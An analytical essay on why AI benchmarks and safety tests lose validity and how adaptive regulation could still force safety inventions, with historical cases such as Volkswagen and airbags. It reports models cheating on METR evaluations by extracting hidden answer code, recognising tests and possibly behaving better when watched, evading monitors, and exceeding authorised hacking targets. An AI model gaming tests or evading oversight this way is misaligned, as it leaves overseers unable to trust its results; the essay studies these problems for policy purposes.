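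Recent models also score high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Astra scored 95.0 percent, and the four other recent models that OpenAI lists scored between 89.2 and 92.5 percent. The test's successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games whose rules the player has to work out. Under the same testing conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent.

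Tests of dangerous skills saturate too. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which checks whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. If a law imposed strict duties on every model above 70 percent, the test would still put Astra in the right category. But it could not show whether the next model was slightly or ten times more dangerous than Astra, so a regulator could not use it to decide how much stronger the safeguards should be.

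Researchers can write harder tests, although these may measure something different. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. With a budget of $300 per problem, the model Astra solved 3 percent. Such a test leaves plenty of room for scores to rise, but nobody can compare the model with a human expert who gets the answers right. According to a May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, designers of new tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, answers that are easy to mark, and human experts who still do better than the models. A regulator who gave up easy marking would have more trouble defending a result in court.

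### Errors that surface late

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real open-source software, and for about 18 months the industry treated it as a standard measure of programming skill. To build the benchmark in 2024, three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The most common fault was a marking program that rejected correct repairs, for example because it required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

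That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If no honest answer could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Some models had also seen the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or details of the wording for certain tasks, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

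OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Its automated review found faults in 200 of the 731 tasks. Because only 73 percent of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

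Problems written by experts also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI repaired 12 problems and removed 7, so 38 percent of the original 50 were flawed.

These faults existed from the start, but while models failed most of the tasks, a broken task looked like a hard one. A marking program that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, so in a safety test of whether a model can attack a hospital's computers, it would make a dangerous model look safe.

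### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

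| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours. On METR's central estimates, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under either alternative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual method would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend, and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

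The choice of scoring method matters more as models cheat more. If a legislature had written METR's method into law when cheating was rare, it would have had little reason to expect a problem.

Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on the same games with two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. It still scored 96.7 percent with that harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

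OpenAI had noticed the effect with an older model, Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from the higher figures, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, ran Astra both ways and now publishes both kinds of result.

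A regulator would have to decide which harness to use. A fixed one allows fair comparisons between companies and years, but it may fall behind attackers' tools. The best available harness shows more of the danger, but scores can then rise even when the model hasn't changed. Even specialists confuse improvements in the harness with improvements in the model. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent from the standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage did so.

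### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to detect a test *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector trained on that activity could tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time. This shows that the models distinguish between the two, but not that they behave differently as a result.

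Larger models may be harder to fool. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models detected tests from the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the prompt. A tester can easily change the format, but inventing a situation that holds up when a model reasons about it takes much more work. However, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes earlier work that found evaluation awareness rises steadily with size, so regulators can't use a model's size to predict when a test will stop working.

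In Astra's system card, a technical report on the model's safety, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one limit on what its alignment tests can show. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's, though that finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company adds that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

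The attack on Hugging Face led to one of the tests behind that last claim. OpenAI gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two tests measure different behaviour, but the improvement was much smaller in the one closer to ordinary work.

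METR warned in June that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. Astra's score of zero doesn't show whether it learned to do this or is simply better behaved, as OpenAI believes.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Car exhaust is far easier to measure than an AI model's behaviour, but Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests for years by detecting when they were being tested. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars, which EPA calls a *defeat device*, turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

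Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, awarded them about $69,000 for the project, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that they fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested in a laboratory.

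On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxides limit and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit (WVU Today, 2015). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) completed their study in May 2014, but EPA did not issue its notice of violation until 18 September 2015. By then, the affected cars included model years 2009 to 2015.

The problem went beyond one company. In a later study of 11 major markets, ICCT found that diesel cars certified in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real driving. Its review of European diesels built before on-road tests began in 2017 found "suspicious" emissions in at least 77 percent of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT took this as a sign that defeat devices were likely.

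A week after its notice, EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). EPA could add these tests without changing the emissions limit, because a portable instrument on the road measures the same gas as one in the laboratory.

AI regulators have no such instrument, and they may also have no one to blame. Somebody had to write the software that let Volkswagen's cars cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for it and a court could punish the company. A model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at its developer intending it.

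### Why a crash test carries over

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI tests have a deeper weakness, which is that a good score on one set of requests guarantees nothing about others. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds, because they understand the causes of the result, such as the car's speed and construction. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine a language model's answer.

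Stanovsky and colleagues showed how fragile the scores are using 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a test based on government rules and company policies. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters or the introductory sentence but not the meaning. They gave all the versions to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

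The experiment used fairly small models, and its judge may have made mistakes. In the typical case, only about a quarter of the paired comparisons showed a difference too large to put down to chance. Larger models with better safeguards may be steadier.

Physical tests are also less reliable than the argument implies. Volkswagen's engineers and regulators understood how nitrogen oxides form, but the official test still failed because the cars ran differently in the laboratory than on the road. A test result applies outside the test only if people understand what causes it and the product behaves normally while being measured. AI may not meet either condition.

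Still, the comparison explains why AI tests go out of date faster. Engineers can apply an old crash test to a new car because the physics is the same. When developers change a model's training or the way it reasons, nobody can be sure that last year's test still predicts the same behaviour. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore stop relying on such tests and instead require human oversight and audits of real results in high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, and clear warnings in low-risk ones. These rules could suit a hospital, but they would not cover a general-purpose model that attacks another company during its own development.

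### Secret tests and fresh ones

Regulators can stop models from learning the answers by keeping a test secret or by replacing its questions. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training had included information about the old software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39.0 percent, and Sol's from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The new flaws may also have been harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Either way, the new test separated the two models much better than the old one.

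People discover new software flaws all the time, so testers could make a new version of this test every few months. But each version would be small, so a few unusually easy flaws could change the result. Testing can also create new dangers. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had known about.

Test questions are hard to keep secret when few organisations can pay for good tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and before the 2026 correction it had the questions and answers for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. This does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the other 20, which OpenAI had not seen. The difference was not statistically significant. But a regulator would not want to depend on a company choosing not to use the answers it holds.

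A secret test also has fewer readers who might spot its errors. Nearly all of FrontierMath was private, and its errors lasted until Epoch AI reviewed the problems with the help of AI. OpenAI thinks capable models now make such errors easier to find. A regulator could use these models to audit a secret test before adopting it and give a few outside experts access to check the results.

A new set of questions does little about evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a new test as a test.

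### Watching models in use

Monitoring what a model does for its users is the nearest equivalent to driving a car with an exhaust monitor. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools for customers, and it can stop activity that looks unauthorised. This covers situations that no tester thought of. But the developer does the measuring, as if regulators had relied on Volkswagen's own road tests. Monitoring also cannot cover copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

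The monitoring may also become less informative. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack. Other experts thought Astra's reported design could make reasoning harder to monitor, and worried that rival companies would copy it.

Incidents can show that a test has missed something, as the Hugging Face attack did. OpenAI turned that attack into a test within about two months. But serious incidents happen too late and too rarely to replace tests. Once developers know what went wrong, they can also train their models to avoid that mistake, so a test based on it may soon stop measuring caution in general.

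### Evaluators with deeper access

Outside evaluators would learn more if they could examine the model and its training as well as its answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving evaluators secure access to a model's internal workings, the company's records and its staff. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as the company's safety culture, and would review a model again after a major change or incident. Automated checks would run continuously.

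Access to a model's internal workings could help evaluators deal with evaluation awareness. Singh and Chaudhary altered both the prompts and the internal activity of several small models to make the models less likely to treat a prompt as a test. On 200 prompts that the models had strongly associated with testing, this changed their behaviour about 71 percent of the time. Evaluators could use such methods to check how much a good score depends on the model recognising the test, although nobody has shown that these methods work as well on frontier models.

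Most evaluators have much less access than this. For its June report, METR could use Sol without guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions based on private information, and it warned the public not to treat the result as formal oversight. It also said that traditional pre-release testing cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

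### How long a standard stays wrong

Suppose a test works for *v* months and then fails, and regulators need *d* months to notice and replace it. If this keeps happening, the standard relies on a bad test for this share of the time:

> *d* / (*v* + *d*)

If a safety test stays valid for six months and the regulator then takes six months to replace it, the standard relies on an invalid test half the time. Cutting the delay to one month reduces that share to a seventh. If faster AI progress then shortens the life of each test to two months, the share rises to a third, even though the regulator still takes only a month to replace it.

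Regulators can do more than shorten the delay when a test saturates or its answers leak. They can see scores approaching the ceiling and have the next version ready, so a standard for hacking skill could stay valid through many changes of test. Faults in the marking are present from the first day, and an audit only reduces the time before someone finds them. Evaluation awareness is the hardest case, because a model that behaves well only in tests gives the regulator no reason to suspect that the test is invalid.

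The remedies therefore mostly shorten the time that a standard is wrong. How much harm it does in that time depends on what the law lets a developer do with an old result. A saturated hacking test can safely keep a model under strict duties, because the model has shown it has the skill. It would be much riskier to exempt a model because it did badly on an old test or behaved perfectly in one. A legislature could let old results count only against a developer, and make every approval lapse unless fresh tests and evidence from real use support it. Developers would then bear most of the burden of an outdated test, including some who had built a safe model.

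## Whether a standard that can be changed still makes firms invent

Technology forcing works only if companies believe that a rule will hold, but officials must be able to change an adaptive standard. A developer that starts research to meet such a standard has to guess what it will require when the research is done. If the developer expects the government to back down, it can save money by not doing the research. It may also hold off if it expects officials to change the tests so much that its work no longer counts.

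Economists have analysed this conflict since the 1980s, often with the delays to the 1970 car limits in mind. In their models, a standard that can be changed can weaken firms' incentive to invent, but how much depends on who can change it, whether they can tighten or loosen it, and what they are responding to.

### What a company expects to pay

Suppose a law gives AI developers a deadline to find a reliable way of confining their agents during tests. A developer would have to spend $100 million on research to comply. If it misses the deadline, it pays a penalty of $150 million, unless the government relaxes the rule first. If *p* is the chance of that, the developer saves money by investing only when:

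> 100 < 150 × (1 − *p*)

Complying costs less than the expected penalty from waiting when *p*, the chance of relief, is below one third. A company that saw a 40 percent chance of relief would expect to pay $90 million by waiting, which is less than the $100 million cost of complying. It would therefore do no research, even though the full penalty is $150 million.

Research can also fail. If it has an 80 percent chance of success, the developer invests only when *p* is below one sixth. At 60 percent, the developer never invests, even when it is certain that the rule will stand. A legislature could raise the penalty, but companies may not believe that a very harsh one would be enforced. If doubling the penalty to $300 million raised the chance of relief from 30 to 70 percent, the expected penalty would fall from $105 million to $90 million, and a company that would have invested would now wait.

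The chance that the government will relax the rule also depends on what other companies do. Suppose the chance is 80 percent if no company complies, but only 10 percent if at least one does.

| What the other developers do | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of investing |
|---|---|---|
| They invest | $135 million | $100 million |
| They all wait | $30 million | $100 million |

Each developer does best by copying the others, so the same law could produce an industry that invents or one that waits. The companies would prefer to wait together, because each would then expect to pay $30 million instead of $100 million. A developer might still invent while the others wait if it could take customers from rivals that had to pay the penalty, but with these numbers the extra business would have to be worth about $78 million.

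Now suppose officials can tighten the rule but never relax it. The developer invests, because investing costs $100 million and the penalty is $150 million. But if officials would respond to its success by adding a requirement that costs another $60 million, and would leave the rule alone if it failed, success would cost $160 million and the developer would do better to fail and pay the penalty. This problem disappears if officials will add the requirement either way, because the developer can't avoid it by holding back.

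A change of test can have the same effect as relief. Let *r* be the chance that a new test makes the developer's research worthless, so that it pays for the research and the penalty as well. It then invests only when:

> (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) > 2/3

The developer would go ahead if it faced only a 20 percent chance of relief or only a 20 percent chance of a worthless result. If it faces both, the left side is 0.64, so it waits.

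However, good research can keep its value when the test changes. A sound method of confining agents should pass any fair test of confinement, while a trick that works only on last year's test will fail the next one. Frequent new tests can therefore discourage cheating and still reward real inventions, as long as they keep measuring the same danger.

### Success that brings a harder target

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) examines a similar problem for a business whose target next year depends on its results this year. A factory manager under central planning can earn a bonus by producing more, but the planners will then expect at least as much the following year. The manager therefore has to weigh the bonus against a harder target later. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

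Yao (1988) applied the idea to technology forcing in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*. According to Puller's (2006) summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator in Yao's model can't commit to a standard in advance and doesn't fully know what the industry could invent. If firms in the industry decide on their research jointly, they have a reason to do too little, because the regulator may mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability.

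Companies can go further and refuse to invest at all. Gersbach and Glazer show in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that this can force a government to abandon a rule that would be worthwhile only if companies had already invested. A tax on emissions may not solve the problem, but tradeable permits can. The likely reason is that a company that cuts its emissions can sell spare permits to those that did not, so it can gain by investing first. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a developer that exceeds a safety standard can't sell the excess to a rival.

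Andrew Kleit, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, asked why technology forcing ever works if governments can always back down. In the model of Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, a company can improve its product early and cheaply, or at the last minute and expensively. If *a* measures the cost of early work, *b* the cost of late work and *p* the chance that the president will grant relief, the company does this share of the early work that would be best for society:

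> (1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *p*))

If the same improvement costs three times as much at the last minute, a 50 percent chance of relief from the standard reduces early work only to 80 percent of the ideal level. A 90 percent chance reduces it to 31 percent. Real research programmes can often be scaled up or down in this way, so some doubt about a rule may shrink them rather than end them.

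Kleit gives two reasons why companies might expect a government to refuse relief from a standard. The agency answers to a congressional committee whose members argued for the law, so its officials may enforce it even when relief would be better for the country. A president may also refuse because granting relief once would show companies that he can and will do so, which would remove their reason to invest before the next deadline.

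Neither reason always prevails. In 1975, Congress set fuel economy standards for cars from 1978 onwards. In 1984 and 1985, carmakers asked for relief from the standards for the following years, and the government granted it only when each model year was about to start. By then, the companies had no time to do more research, and if the government had refused, they could have complied only by restricting which cars they sold.

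### When a company wants its rivals to face a harder rule

A company with an invention may want a stricter rule that its rivals would struggle to meet. Puller uses a numerical example to compare this incentive with the ratchet effect. In the example, a regulator requires companies to cut the harm from each unit they sell, and either commits to the standard or revises it after seeing their research.

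| | Required cut in harm | Research per company (arbitrary units) | Share of the possible public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, fixed standard | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One company, revisable standard | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two companies, fixed standard | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two companies, revisable standard | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist facing a revisable standard does no research, and the regulator settles for a weaker rule. When two companies compete, a revisable standard works almost as well as a fixed one, because if either company held back on research, the other could invent something, prompt a stricter standard and gain an advantage.

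A standard that can be changed makes firms invent only if the inventor can keep most of the benefit. With two companies, both stop doing research when 80 percent of one's technology leaks to the other. Frontier AI has several competing developers, which should help, but they often publish their safety methods, and researchers move between companies. Secrecy would strengthen the incentive to invent but leave rivals' models less safe.

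The difference between the two companies' compliance costs also matters. If it is small, the regulator may ease the standard to preserve competition, which leaves the lower-cost company little reason to invent. If it is larger, that company may do more research under a revisable standard than under a fixed one, because a stricter rule could drive its rival out. Puller warns that all these results depend on the numbers and the kind of competition he assumes.

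*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) also found, in laboratory experiments on pay and output, that competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. But the experiments studied a labour market, in which workers and employers compete for one another. AI developers under a single national standard couldn't move to a more generous regulator without leaving that country's market.

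A company that wants a stricter rule may also try to shape it around its own product. In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it was seeking a patent. The state's new standard overlapped with Unocal's formula, and courts later let the company collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. An AI developer could do something similar by helping to write a standard that only its own method of monitoring agents could meet.

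### Airbags and electric cars

American regulators weakened two of their best-known technology-forcing rules. In 1969 the highway safety agency proposed requiring cars to protect people in a crash without anyone having to fasten a belt. Its 1970 rule required this for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats by July 1974. Everyone understood that the agency had airbags in mind, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

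In October 1971 the agency accepted an alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Ford chose it instead of airbags. General Motors had built 1,000 cars with airbags for testing and ordered 100,000 sensor systems, but it sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976. It then gave up and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

The government kept changing course. In 1981 the agency cancelled the requirement, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the agency had not given adequate reasons for doing so. The government issued a new rule in 1984. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began fitting them the next year.

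Lee and colleagues report that Gerard and Lave attribute the slow adoption partly to the safety agency's power to postpone its own deadlines, whereas EPA needed Congress to postpone its deadlines. Carmakers therefore had more to gain by fighting the safety agency. EPA could in fact grant a single year's delay, but the remaining difference fits the first calculation above. A company will think relief more likely if one agency can grant it than if both houses of Congress must vote for it.

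Lee and colleagues doubt that procedure explains everything, because the comparison ignores how carmakers and their suppliers had to work together to develop each technology. They counted American patents from 1968 to 1998 and found that patenting in both emission control and car safety rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s. They think the decline reflected hostility to regulation under President Reagan. That would support the view that companies invent less when they expect weak rules, but other car patents rose and fell in a similar way, so regulation may explain only part of the pattern.

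Whatever the cause, airbags were on sale by 1974, but getting them into every car took much longer. The case is therefore better evidence of how relief from a standard slows the spread of an invention than of whether companies invent.

In 1990, California's air regulator adopted a zero-emission vehicle mandate that required 2 percent of large carmakers' sales in the state to be emission-free in 1998, rising to 10 percent in 2003. In 1996 the regulator dropped the requirements for the years before 2003, and later revisions gave companies credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors leased its electric EV1 to drivers from 1996, then took nearly all the cars back and destroyed most of them.

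According to ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), the regulator relaxed the rule because carmakers could not comply at a reasonable cost. But Puller notes that supporters of electric cars accused the companies of suppressing fuel cells to discourage regulation. Under either explanation, few good electric cars would be on sale by the deadline. This is the problem in Yao's model, in which a regulator that sees no invention can't tell whether companies tried and failed or did not try.

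California tightened the mandate again once batteries had improved, largely thanks to lithium-ion cells developed for portable electronics. In 2022 the state adopted a rule that would end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel the federal permission the rule depended on, and California sued. Throughout these revisions, companies could trade credits, and Tesla earned money by selling them to carmakers that fell short. Gersbach and Glazer recommend this kind of reward for moving first, although Tesla's came more than a decade after the original mandate.

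### Televisions that arrived after the standard

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1998, bases future efficiency standards on the most efficient product already on sale. By a target year, each company's products must on average be about as efficient as that product. This resembles a state-of-the-art clause for AI, but under Top Runner, companies know in advance how their own products will affect the rule.

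The government set the efficiency standard for televisions around February 2009 and enforced it from April 2012. The average model introduced in 2011 used 52 percent less electricity than the average one from 2008. But Amano (2016), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, found that the efficiency of the best new models jumped just after the government had set the standard. Companies seem to have held back their most efficient televisions until releasing them could no longer make the standard stricter.

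In a later version of *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, Amano and Ohashi (2018) used simulations to estimate what companies would have done under other rules. They found that holding back was common and no company had a reason to push the standard up, even though six manufacturers competed for most of the market. Amano had earlier thought that some companies might have pushed it up for cheaper televisions. The later result is a reason not to rely on competition to cancel out the ratchet effect, which Amano and Ohashi expect to dominate when companies have similar costs.

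The study concerns when companies sold better televisions, not whether they invented them. Amano treated the pace of invention as given, partly because the manufacturers bought important components from the same suppliers. The programme required only what at least one product could already do, so it wasn't technology-forcing.

Such a rule could be more dangerous for AI than it was for televisions. A developer that found a better way to confine its agents might keep it secret until regulators had set the level, and other companies' agents could escape in the meantime. Regulators could reduce the problem by basing the level on how much safety people need instead of on the best result so far.

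### A treaty that became stricter

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best example of a rule that changed without discouraging companies from inventing. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

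Article 2 of the treaty made this fairly easy. The members can adjust the timetable for any chemical already on the list, by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. The adjustment then binds every member without needing approval from national parliaments. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires a formal amendment, which applies only in countries that ratify it.

DuPont, the leading American producer of CFCs, spent more than $400 million on replacements, according to Puller. It supported the treaty and announced that it would start its own phase-out a year early. The head of the United Nations Environment Programme said of the negotiations, "It was all who was going to gain an edge over who." Some analysts think DuPont wanted to regain a market it was losing to smaller producers, which were far behind on replacements.

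A harder target therefore helped the company that had invested most, whereas Japan's television makers expected one to cost them money. The reason for tightening also differed. Countries acted largely because scientists had found the ozone layer in worse condition than they had thought. A company couldn't have prevented that by hiding its research, although the existence of replacements surely made agreement easier.

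One success doesn't show that tightening always works. CFCs were a small group of chemicals made by a few companies, and governments could measure how much each country produced. If the replacements had failed, members might have used the same procedure to delay the phase-out.

All these products also changed slowly compared with AI. Carmakers had about three years to prepare for the first airbag deadline, and seven or more years under California's original mandate. Television makers had about three years from when the level was set to when it was enforced. At recent rates, the length of tasks that AI can handle would grow more than 500-fold in three years. A developer might accept that a rule could change once during its research, as DuPont did, but hesitate if the rule could change ten times.

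### Anthropic's pledge to pause

No government has yet run a technology-forcing programme for frontier AI, so the nearest evidence comes from a company's voluntary commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate, which in principle gave Anthropic a strong reason to invent them in time.

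Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3, which took effect in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading American developers are so close together that this exception could apply most of the time. In the calculation above, the change raised Anthropic's chance of relief close to the point where the threat of a pause no longer mattered. The exception also depends on rivals, as in the example where companies wait together, so if none of the leading developers has adequate safeguards, none of them has to stop.

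The main defence of the change is that a company that stops alone lets less careful developers take the lead, and may lose the influence and advanced models it needs for safety research. This argument is serious against a promise by one company, but much weaker against a law that binds all of them. A second defence is that a pledge nobody expects the company to keep does little good, so an honest statement of when it would stop is better. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing risk reports and a plan for improving safety, which outsiders can criticise.

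Anthropic's later behaviour partly supports its defenders, because it delayed its training in November 2026 although no pledge forced it to. But a researcher or supplier deciding in 2025 whether to spend years on better safeguards could not have counted on a voluntary delay. The rewrite shows how easily a promise can change when the company that benefits from relaxing it also decides whether to relax it.

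### A fixed goal with tests that can change

The best compromise is probably for a legislature to specify the harm to be prevented, the required level of safety and the penalty, and let an agency or licensed verifiers change the tests. For agents that escape during testing, the law might set a maximum escape rate and a deadline for developers to meet it. Testers could then add new escape tests whenever they liked, while developers kept working towards the same target.

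This design would keep the chance of relief low, because a developer would have to persuade the legislature instead of one agency. It should also limit the chance that a new test makes honest research worthless, because testers would need a new law to start testing for a different danger. If each chance were 10 percent, the left side of the earlier inequality would be 0.81, which is above two thirds, so the developer would invest.

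The law would need a way to deal with a goal that proves impossible. Like the 1970 car law, it could allow one short delay on strict conditions, but grant it to individual companies instead of the whole industry. A developer that met the goal would gain an advantage over those still waiting for permission, so companies would have less reason to wait together.

If the required level has to rise, the legislature should schedule the increase in advance or link it to evidence about the danger, as the ozone treaty's members did. It should avoid basing the level on the best developer's results, because companies could then hide their progress, as Japan's television makers apparently did. Safety methods are easier to hide than televisions, which have to be on sale to earn money.

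The cases support parts of this design but don't test the whole. The airbag case suggests that relief should be hard to get, though researchers disagree about how much of the delay came from procedure. Top Runner shows how a standard can discourage companies from revealing what they can do, but not whether they would have invented more under another rule. The ozone treaty shows that companies can keep investing while a deadline moves, if it moves in a direction they expect. After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA changed its tests and kept its emission limits, which is close to what AI would need. But it did so to catch cheating on an existing standard, not to force a new invention.

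The design also relies on distinguishing a change in the test from a change in the goal, which AI regulators may struggle to do. Two tests of whether an agent will escape may measure different things, unlike two tests of the same exhaust gas. A developer that passes one and fails the next may reasonably believe that officials have changed the goal. Regulators could run the old and new tests side by side for a while and publish how the same models scored on both, but they may not have time if each test stays in use for only a few months.
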